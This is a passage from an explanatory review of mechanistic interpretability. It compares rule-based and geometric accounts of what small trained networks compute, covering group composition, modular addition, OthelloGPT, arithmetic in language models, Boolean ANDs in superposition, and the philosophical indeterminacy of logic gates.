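| Score at frequency 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Score at frequency 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Any cut-off between 0.5 and 2 turns this total into the AND of the two coset rules. A network could therefore work entirely with angles and still follow a rule exactly.

### Rearranging five items

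A group is a set whose members one can combine in pairs and undo. Examples include the numbers modulo 6 and the 120 ways of rearranging five items. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to take two rearrangements and identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

Their account is geometric. A matrix is a table of numbers that moves points in space. One can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the two rearrangements combined. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation. With three items, for example, the points can be the corners of an equilateral triangle, which each rearrangement turns or flips. With five items, they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues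 proposed that the network works in three steps.

1. It converts the two inputs into matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices.
3. For each of the 120 possible answers, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is largest for the right answer.

In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs: the four-dimensional representation above and a one-dimensional representation called the sign. Replacing the real outputs with an approximation that used only these two representations cut the error on test examples by 70%. The input weights occupied only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number required for these two representations (16 matrix entries and one sign).

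In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and gave a rule-based account. They noticed that the input to most units took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. A coset of rearrangements can be a set such as "everything that moves item 1 to place 5", which has 24 members.

The simplest units deal with the sign of a rearrangement, which is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd otherwise. Combining two rearrangements gives an odd result exactly when one is odd and the other even, so the network has to compute XOR. One unit receives +1 from an even left input or an odd right input, and −1 from an odd left input or an even right input. Its sum is 2 when the left is even and the right is odd, −2 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. After the ReLU it fires only for "left even and right odd", and a second unit can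 cover the opposite case.

Other units test where an item ends up, for example whether item 1 ends in place 5. The first rearrangement moves item 1 to one of five middle places, and the second moves the contents of one middle place to place 5. The unit's weights give the middle places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit adds the value of the place that leads to place 5 and subtracts the value of the place where item 1 went. The sum is 0 only when these are the same place, which means item 1 ends in place 5. Of the 25 possible combinations, five give 0, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one. The unit is active when the sum is positive, and a second unit with all the signs reversed is active when it is negative, so both are inactive only when item 1 ends in place 5.

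### Why the outputs could not decide

The two accounts predict almost the same outputs. In the four-dimensional representation, the diagonal total for a candidate answer equals the number of items it puts in the right place, minus 1. This total is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. The number of items in the right place also equals the number of cosets of the form "item i ends in place j" that the candidate shares with the right answer. Stander and colleagues pointed out that a network that counts shared cosets will therefore look as if it multiplies matrices.

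They looked for evidence inside the network instead. The only matrix multiplication they found was for the sign, where this means multiplying +1s and −1s. Removing every unit whose values did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They then changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions.

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
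|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also cut the average loss, the quantity that training reduces, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains this drop, since the absolute value responds to negative sums as well as positive ones, which lets one unit replace two. Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect the improvement under the matrix account.

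These results seemed to favour the rules, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right and found results in the same direction. They concluded that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it.

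### An explanation that yields a proof

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of a representation permute a small set of points, such as the five points on the sphere. A unit's input from one rearrangement depends on how far along a fixed direction that rearrangement sends one of these points. The point can go to only five places, so the input takes at most five values, which is why the units seem to follow coset rules. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five points along the direction.

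They proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions, and that neither description alone is enough. The structure also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The favoured one permutes a set of five points, and a complete circuit needs a unit for each ordered pair of points, or 25 units. The other needs at least ten points, so at least 100 units.

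Wu and colleagues compared explanations by turning them into compact proofs, which guarantee a network's accuracy and take less computation than trying every input. Their method has four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
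4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. It only makes the limit in step 3 larger, so the guaranteed accuracy falls.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. Checking every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. It specifies when a unit's sum should be 0 but gives little information about the other sums or the output weights, so the proof has to assume the worst case for them. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it alone either. Their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its average guarantee was only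 50.4% because it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. Many of the networks with no guarantee visibly departed from the account, for instance because some pairs of points had no unit.

A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an account, since a better proof using the same ideas might raise it. The high guarantees are much stronger evidence in favour. For nearly half of the networks, then, the rule and the direction both describe the units correctly, but neither original account described how the units fit together.

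*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains how training produces this structure. It proves that the weights of each unit almost always converge to a single representation, or to a closely related pair. The weights also take the form of a position measured along a direction, as in Wu and colleagues' account. The theorem covers any finite group, but it assumes an idealised form of gradient descent, training on every input pair, and units that square their input instead of using a ReLU. It explains the directions but not the cosets, because it doesn't require the point being measured to belong to a small set.

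Networks that start from different random weights learn different representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which ones a network has learned only after training it. They can say more about groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, where a unit almost always learns the representation that is strongest in it at the start.

### Addition with a prime modulus

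Cosets depend on divisors. The number 6 has the divisors 2 and 3, but a prime such as 67 has none apart from 1 and itself. Networks learn addition modulo 67 even though it has no useful cosets.

McCracken and colleagues found that most units in the first layer receive the sum of two waves, one for each input:

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where n is the modulus, f is the unit's frequency, and s and t shift the waves. With n = 66 and f = 11, the first wave depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6, so the unit follows exact cosets. With n = 67, f = 11 and no shift, it is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers. It is 1 at a = 0, falls to 0.996 at 6 and 61, and continues down in steps of 6 in either direction until it reaches 0.07 at 29 and 38. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members have similar effects on the unit instead of identical ones.

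A network can combine approximate cosets by adding scores, as in the table for modulo 6. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer may score well at one frequency but is unlikely to score well at all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that random frequencies can separate the right answer from the wrong ones with high probability if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about that rate.

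They also replaced the units of several multilayer networks with fitted waves, and the networks still answered every test example correctly. This fit is the main evidence, because a unit whose input is a wave necessarily fires on an approximate coset. Networks trained modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets, but the researchers found no meaningful difference between the units with exact cosets and the others. For this task the geometry is the more general description, and an exact rule appears when the frequency shares a factor with the modulus.

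A similar dispute concerned two geometric accounts, the "clock" and the "pizza". Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that some networks use the first and others the second. A clock places each pair of inputs at the angle of their sum, so all pairs with the same sum share a point on the circle. A pizza adds the two input points as vectors, so pairs with the same sum lie on a line through the centre of a disc. Pairs whose inputs are far apart on the circle lie close to the centre.

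Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined all the units of one frequency together, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the disc associated with the pizza method. The two networks used the same method, which had looked like two different methods when researchers studied units one at a time.

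### The Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts which moves are legal next from a list of moves such as "D3, E3", without a picture of the board.

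Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the network, could recover the board from its activations with small neural networks but not with linear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that linear probes are 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a disc is black or white, and 99% accurate at predicting whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

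The difference comes from XOR. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. If the network has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, then "black" is the complement of their XOR, and no hyperplane can separate black discs from white ones using only those two directions. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, and Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of up to 98.7% for such probes.

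They also showed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They pushed the activations along a direction to change the owner of one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 wrong predictions, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that although a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer Othello network, only deeper networks use this information to choose moves.

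The other account describes the network's units by narrow if-then rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite one from 2024. One unit fires if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it, but it doesn't depend on who owned them, so other units have to correct its mistakes.

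Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its output from the state of every square, the last move and the discs that just changed colour. Each path through the tree that ends in a high output is an AND of at most four conditions, and the whole tree is an OR of these paths. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in output for 913 of 2,048 units. Linear formulas with few terms did consistently worse.

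Singh and colleagues also tested the trees by replacing the well-explained units with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the units caused a sharp drop in accuracy. In a second test, they switched off the units whose rules matched one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules therefore pick out the right units, but the low 7.7% figure means that other parts of the network usually support the move as well.

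### Rules whose conditions are directions

For Othello, the two accounts mostly describe different parts of one process. For example, the rule "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine" makes C0 legal along a diagonal. If these three facts have directions at right angles to each other, and each fact adds 1 along its direction when true, then a unit whose weight vector is the sum of the three directions, with a threshold of 2.5, computes their AND. The network then stores the facts as directions, and the unit applies a rule to them. In support of this picture, Singh and colleagues found that their trees worked about as well when given measurements along the probe directions as when given the true state of the board.

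The rules also produce the directions. The unit that responds to A4 changes what the network stores about three squares, and later units use the result. This makes it less likely that the network has the general procedure for updating the whole board that the probes' success might suggest. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes correct. For crowded boards, it may have shortcuts that don't depend on every square.

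Other results limit both accounts. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the network trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. So a network can predict well and have a decodable board while relying on patterns that hold only in familiar games.

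The 192 directions (64 squares in three states each) may share structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe with one vector for each square and one for each state. The probe represents "D4 is mine" by multiplying every number in the vector for D4 by every number in the vector for "mine", a construction Smolensky proposed in 1990. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes.

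This saving is smaller than it looks, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect the probe's answer, so two directions per square, or 65,536 numbers in total, are enough. Interventions with the new probe and with ordinary probes both left almost no errors, so they don't favour either description. The best evidence for shared structure is that the arrangement of the square vectors followed the rows and columns of the board, although the probe's design didn't specify which squares are neighbours. If that structure is real, the directions are parts of a system that combines squares with states, much as a sentence combines a subject with a predicate.

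Linear probes can also detect rule-breaking in a network's activations. Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and playing out of turn. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.83. They did not test whether changing the activations along these directions would make the network play illegal moves, leaving that to future work.

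### Arithmetic in language models

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, language models add numbers by combining angles on the circles of a helix. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues gave a competing account in 2024, describing arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb. They found a small set of units that matter for arithmetic. Each unit fires for a particular pattern, such as a first number within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. They concluded that most of the correct answers come from many such rules combined, not from a single general method.

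Threshold units that receive a helix as input would show such patterns. On the circle with period 10, numbers that end in 7 share a point, and those that end in 6 or 8 are 36 degrees away. A unit whose weight vector points at the 7s gets an input of 1 for those numbers and 0.81 for their neighbours, so a threshold of 0.9 makes it follow the rule "the number ends in 7". On the circle with period 100, a unit that points at 50 with a threshold of 0.8 fires for every number from 40 to 60, and again from 140 to 160. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 widens the first range to 34–66 without changing the direction.

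Such rules can also be combined to identify a single answer. Only one number between 8 and 17 ends in 2, so a unit for the range and a unit for the last digit together give 12 as the answer to 7 + 5. The numbers ending in 2 form a coset, the set of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 10.

The accounts conflict over whether there is a general method. If the model combines angles, each unit's pattern should follow from its direction and threshold, and the units of one period should cover the circle evenly, whereas if it has learned separate rules, the patterns could be irregular and leave gaps. The two are easy to confuse. In the small networks, units that seemed to follow separate partial rules turned out to belong to a shared geometry once researchers studied them in groups.

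Feucht and colleagues found units in Llama-3.1-8B that the model reuses across different tasks. This is further evidence of a shared method for those units, but it doesn't show that every unit with a role in arithmetic is part of it. A more direct test would be to check whether positions on the helix predict exactly which numbers make each of the units that Nikankin and colleagues classified by rule fire.

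## Boolean formulas recovered from trained weights, 2024–2026

In a language model, several arithmetic units that each fire for a broad pattern can together pick out one answer. A layer can compute a Boolean formula in a similar way, spreading each AND over several units and using each unit for several ANDs. No single unit then matches a clause of the formula, but a person who knows which units work together can read the formula from the weights.

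### Sharing units among ANDs

For two on-or-off inputs, ReLU(x + y − 1) is exactly AND, since it outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs with one such unit per pair takes 499,500 units. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a layer can compute them all with far fewer units if only a few inputs are on at once.

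Their layer connects each unit to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a unit outputs 0 unless at least two of its inputs are on. A later layer reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the outputs of all the units connected to both inputs. If there are 10,000 units and each connects to each input with probability 0.1, any pair shares about 100 units. If three of the 1,000 inputs are on, the expected averages are as follows.

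| State of the pair | Other inputs that are on | Average output of the shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.1 |
| One on | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both off | 3 | 0.03 |

A cut-off at 0.5 gives the right answer for nearly every pair, so 10,000 units can replace 499,500. The other active inputs interfere little because most of a pair's shared units have no connection to them.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of units an AND layer needs grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that this is still about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, which form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of units grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. Small errors would build up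 in deep networks, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers.

They also proved that a linear probe can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. They suggested this could explain why probes find XORs of arbitrary features in language models. The result also means that a successful probe for an AND is weak evidence that training produced the AND or that later layers use it.

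### The minimum number of units

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved limits on this kind of sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They derived their lower bound by counting the tasks that one network design must be able to perform. Suppose a design must be able to compute any ordered list of a million ANDs by changing only its weights. Different lists need different weights, and a million ANDs can appear in 1,000,000! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, which would fit in a single square layer of about 1,520 units.

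In general, computing m ANDs takes at least on the order of m log m bits of parameters. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, this requires at least on the order of √(m log m) units, so n units can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. A layer can store exponentially many features, so computing new features takes far more units than storing the same number.

Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to the limit, using about √m × log m units when at most two inputs are on. Its basic step assigns each AND a random set of units. Both inputs of the AND connect to every unit in the set, so each unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), apart from interference from other ANDs that use the same unit. This works best when each input is used in only a few ANDs, and the construction handles heavily used inputs differently.

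Hänni and colleagues' layer uses fewer units than this lower bound without contradicting it. Shi and colleagues explain that the layer always computes the AND of every pair in a fixed order, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each pair of inputs its own threshold unit and asked how many dimensions the vector storing the inputs needs. With m features stored along random directions and k of them active, the familiar AND unit with a threshold of 1.5 needs about 8k ln m dimensions to get every answer right on a typical input, provided ln k is much smaller than ln m. Moving the threshold close to 2 reduces this to 2k ln m.

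The best threshold is nearly 2, rather than halfway between 1 and 2, because pairs with one active feature greatly outnumber pairs with two and so create many more chances for a false alarm. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to nearly 2 doubles the interference needed for a false alarm. Interference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so a quarter as many dimensions are enough.

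### A network trained on eight ANDs

These constructions show what weights can do, not what training finds. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for similar codes in trained networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Their main example has 16 on-or-off inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. They paired the inputs at random and trained the network on the OR of the eight resulting ANDs:

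(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or (x₀ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₁₂) or (x₇ and x₁₅) or (x₈ and x₁₀) or (x₁ and x₁₄).

The training set had 30,000 examples, each with two to six inputs on, and the formula was equally likely to be true or false. The network received only the inputs and the right answers.

Adler and colleagues rearranged the disordered-looking 16 × 16 table of first-layer weights by placing the columns of paired inputs side by side and keeping only the hidden units with positive output weights. In every remaining row, the two weights in each pair were almost identical. The researchers call the units where both weights are positive the pair's code. The code is units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 for x₃ and x₁₁, and units 0, 6, 8 and 14 for x₉ and x₁₃.

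In feature channel coding, all the inputs to an AND connect to the same set of units, and each unit computes a soft version of the AND, ReLU(x + y − b), where b is learned rather than fixed at 1. As in the simplest threshold units, the bias separates AND from OR. Over ten training runs, the hidden units with positive output weights had an average bias of −0.61 for formulas of this type and 0.008 when the network learned a plain OR of all the inputs.

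The network had enough units for a simpler solution, with one unit for each of the eight ANDs and eight units left over. Adler and colleagues suggest that training rarely finds this solution because many more solutions use overlapping codes.

### What unit 4 can and cannot tell apart

Unit 4 is part of the codes for four ANDs: x₃ with x₁₁, x₀ with x₄, x₇ with x₁₅, and x₁ with x₁₄. If its eight positive weights are about equal and its other inputs are off, its rule is "at least 2 of these 8 inputs are on". Any of 28 pairs satisfies that rule, but only four appear in the formula. The unit responds about equally to x₃ with x₁₁, which makes the formula true, and to x₃ with x₄, which doesn't.

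The units together can distinguish these cases. The inputs x₃ and x₁₁ share six units, while x₃ and x₄ share only units 0 and 4. If every weight in the codes and every output weight were 1, and every bias were −1, the first pair would contribute 6 to the output and the second pair would contribute 2.

That difference isn't enough by itself, because the output unit in this network has no bias and any positive total, including 2, counts as "true". The network therefore also needs hidden units with negative output weights, which provide evidence against the formula. Adler and colleagues call these units negative witnesses. In them, the two inputs of an AND have weights of opposite sign.

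Unit 3, for example, has positive weights from x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight from x₁₁. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, it would output 2 when x₃ and x₄ are on, and 0 when x₃ and x₁₁ are on, because their contributions cancel. An output weight of −2 would then lower the total for x₃ with x₄ from 2 to −2 and leave the total for x₃ with x₁₁ at 6.

Each negative witness detects only one of the two mixed cases, like the sign units in the networks that combine rearrangements, although Adler and colleagues say that the negative witnesses essentially compute XOR.

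### Recovering the formula

The matching columns allow a simple way to find the formula from the first-layer weights alone.

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. For each input, find the other input whose column of values correlates most strongly with its own.
3. Conclude that the formula joins those two inputs by AND.

Without the first step, the positive and negative units would partly cancel in the correlation, because paired weights have the same sign in the positive units and opposite signs in the negative ones. The method does not use activations, biases or output weights. It can match inputs inconsistently, pairing one input with a second but the second with a third.

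Adler and colleagues tested this method on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training-set size. With enough training data, the method almost always recovered the whole formula. It needed about as much data as the network needed to make few errors on new inputs, so recovery failed mostly when the network hadn't learned the formula either. Guessing would correctly match any one of the 16 inputs only one time in 15.

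The method depends on knowing the kind of formula in advance. It then only has to identify one of the 2,027,025 ways to pair 16 inputs, which takes about 21 bits. It also doesn't show which logical operator joins the paired inputs. Adler and colleagues trained another network on an AND of eight ORs, such as "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂)", and again found shared codes for the paired inputs. This time the codes lay mainly in units with negative output weights, and each computed something like "neither x₃ nor x₁₁". Telling the two kinds of formula apart therefore also requires checking the signs of the weights and biases.

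Someone who knew that the formula was an OR of pairs could also recover it without examining the network's weights, by switching on each of the 120 possible pairs and noting which eight gave "true". The weight analysis is therefore mainly useful for showing how the network gets its answers. In rule-extraction terms, the analysis is decompositional, but its rules belong to sets of units rather than single units.

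### Where training error sets in

Adler and colleagues tested the limits of these codes by training networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on larger formulas. Each formula had between 2 and 64 clauses, and each clause was an AND of four inputs. Most false examples were hard ones, with three of a clause's four inputs on. At all three network sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units.

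They explain this by how many codes fit into the weights. About half of the hidden units have positive output weights, and about half of the 32 weights into each of those units are positive. With j hidden units, that gives about j/2 × 16 = 8j positive weights. Each clause uses four of them every time it appears in a unit, so the weights can hold 2j appearances, or an average of 2j/k for each of k clauses. When k equals j, each clause appears in two units on average. In the trained networks, errors began when this average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.

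The evidence for these codes is strongest when there are few clauses. With four clauses and 64 units, each clause had all four weights positive in about 14 of the positive units, compared with about two expected if signs were random. With 64 clauses and 64 units, the packing estimate is also about two, so it no longer distinguishes a code from chance. Networks can exceed this estimate, because clauses that share inputs can share positive weights. Adler and colleagues report that the trained networks stayed above the random level even with 64 clauses, and that training error closely tracked the number of clauses that had no unit with all their weights positive.

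The number of clauses a network can learn also depends on the task. Networks could learn many more two-input clauses, which overlap more, than four-input clauses. With four-input clauses, they failed once there was roughly one clause per unit, far below the limit of about n²/log n that Adler and Shavit proved for pairwise ANDs in a network of n units. Adler and colleagues therefore say that these networks don't really compute in superposition.

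*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) examined a network at this limit, with eight hidden units and eight four-input clauses. The network had clear codes for some clauses and blurred codes for others. Splitting the units by clause, while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, separated the blurred clauses and improved accuracy.

Negative witnesses mattered more for these formulas than one would expect from the codes alone. In networks with 32 units and four clauses, the positive codes had settled by the second pass through the training data, when the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after the negative units developed a pattern such as weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 with a bias of 1. Such a unit outputs 0 when the whole clause is on, and 1 when one of the three inputs with negative weights is missing. It also outputs 0 when only the fourth input is missing, so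 other units have to detect that case.

### A pattern-matching task

Adler and colleagues also trained a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 0s and 1s. This rule can be written as an OR of four-input ANDs, but the network received only examples. It was right about 99% of the time, and each possible position of the four 1s had a code of about 13 units on average.

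The codes were taken from the weights and used to interpret the hidden activations on new inputs. Across 50 training runs, they identified the exact starting positions of every run of four in 83% of cases, although the network was never trained to report positions. On the yes-or-no question, the codes were wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% for the network itself. The codes leave out the negative witnesses, so they describe only part of how the network decides.

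### Codes without separate sets of units

Other networks trained on logic don't develop separate codes. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. The networks usually had 1,000 hidden units, and usually three inputs were on at a time. Every unit contributed to every AND. Each of a unit's weights took one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, with no visible pattern in which weights took which value.

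For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four groups by the signs of their weights on those inputs. The average outputs below are calculated with these values and a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

| Group of units | Neither input on | Only the second on | Only the first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B: only the first positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
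| C: only the second positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D: both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + D − B − C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is AND. Hänni and colleagues use the same principle to read ANDs from a random layer, adding the units where the two weights have the same sign and subtracting the rest. Newgas notes that other combinations of the four groups give any other function of the two inputs, so the same hidden layer could also be used to compute their XOR, and the first-layer weights alone don't determine which gates the network computes. Training still produced this arrangement when there were enough hidden units to give every AND its own unit.

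The tasks plausibly explain the difference from Adler and colleagues' networks. Their main formula used each input in one AND, so the weights could reflect a particular pairing. In Newgas's task, every input pairs equally with every other, so there is no particular pairing to recover.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) restricts training to networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, XOR and OR. This ensures a readable formula and so avoids the recovery problem, but it can't show whether ordinary training produces such a formula.

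### Computing more functions than there are units

A network that computes in superposition must compute more functions than it has hidden units. One early claim to have trained such a network was mistaken. The network had 50 hidden units and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. As Shi and colleagues recount, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the target. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

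In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result by changing the measure of error. Under the usual squared error, their network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. When they raised each error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input had large positive weights, around 0.34, to five to seven units and weights near zero to the rest. Each unit served 10 to 12 inputs.

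To test these codes, they moved the hidden values produced by one input onto the units in another input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of the same length, the largest output switched to the one for the second input. This is direct evidence that the set of active units determines which output responds. The functions were graded, not Boolean, so the result supports shared codes as a way of computing but does not recover a logical formula.

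### Beyond one hidden layer

In larger networks, the inputs to a layer are usually directions instead of separate units. Adler and colleagues imitated this by passing the 16 inputs through a fixed matrix before the first trained layer. The trained weights then looked random. Multiplying them by the fixed matrix revealed the codes again, because the result contains the dot product of each unit's weight vector with each input's direction. A reader therefore has to know the directions in such a network before reading its units as logic gates.

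The experimenters knew these directions because they had chosen the matrix. In a deeper network, they would have to work out the features each layer produces before reading the next. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure for this but have no general method for the main step, and suggest that sparse autoencoders might supply the directions. Their extensions kept a single hidden layer. With 32 hidden units and eight four-input clauses per output, a network with two outputs got both right 97% of the time, and one with three got all of them right 95% of the time. With four outputs (32 clauses in total), the error rate rose to about a third.

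Evidence from language models is less direct. In theory, a network computing in superposition needs to correct errors along its feature directions in particular. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this by disturbing activations in the residual stream. Small disturbances had little effect, as expected if the models correct errors. The models were more sensitive to disturbances along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of two of them, which suggests the candidate directions have a special role. These results fit computation in superposition but don't identify any gates.

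*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a small example of a shared code in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic units in one layer instead of a single unit for red. The researchers used transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer's computation using features that are rarely active. Some of these features combined two to four of the original units and responded only to red. As with unit 4, the combination was more specific than its members. But the researchers found this combination from activations, not from weights alone, and they describe the single case as preliminary evidence.

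## Why one network admits many logical readings, 2001–2026

Adler and colleagues could read a formula from their network's weights because they already knew what kind of formula it had learned. Without that knowledge, several formulas may fit the same network equally well. Philosophers had already found this problem in single logic gates. Neural network researchers hoped a causal test would settle which formula is right, but many formulas often pass it.

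### One gate, two truth tables

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate whose output voltage is high (1.0–1.5 volts) only if both input voltages are high, and low (0.2–0.7 volts) otherwise. What the gate computes depends on which voltage stands for "true".

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
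| low, low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low, high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high, low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high, high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

The third column is the truth table of AND, and the last is that of OR. Nothing physical changes here, whereas recoding a unit's inputs as −1 and +1 changes the numbers it receives. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

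Exchanging true and false throughout a function's truth table gives its dual. AND and OR are duals, as are XOR and its complement. NOT is its own dual, so a gate that computes NOT does so under either labelling. The share of functions that are their own duals falls from four in 16 for two inputs to one in 65,536 for five.

In the −1/+1 code, the swap leaves a threshold unit's weights unchanged and turns its threshold from θ to −θ. AND, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, becomes OR, with a threshold of −1. A three-input majority gate has a threshold of 0, so it remains a majority gate. The directional reading therefore barely changes, because the weights define the same direction and only the threshold differs.

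Reading a unit as a direction still depends on what its inputs stand for. Fresco and colleagues describe a device that adds its two inputs. If the inputs are logarithms, the same device multiplies. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 5, which can mean 2 + 3 = 5 or, with base-10 logarithms, 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. They argue that both descriptions fit part of a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects.

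### Shagrir's argument from content

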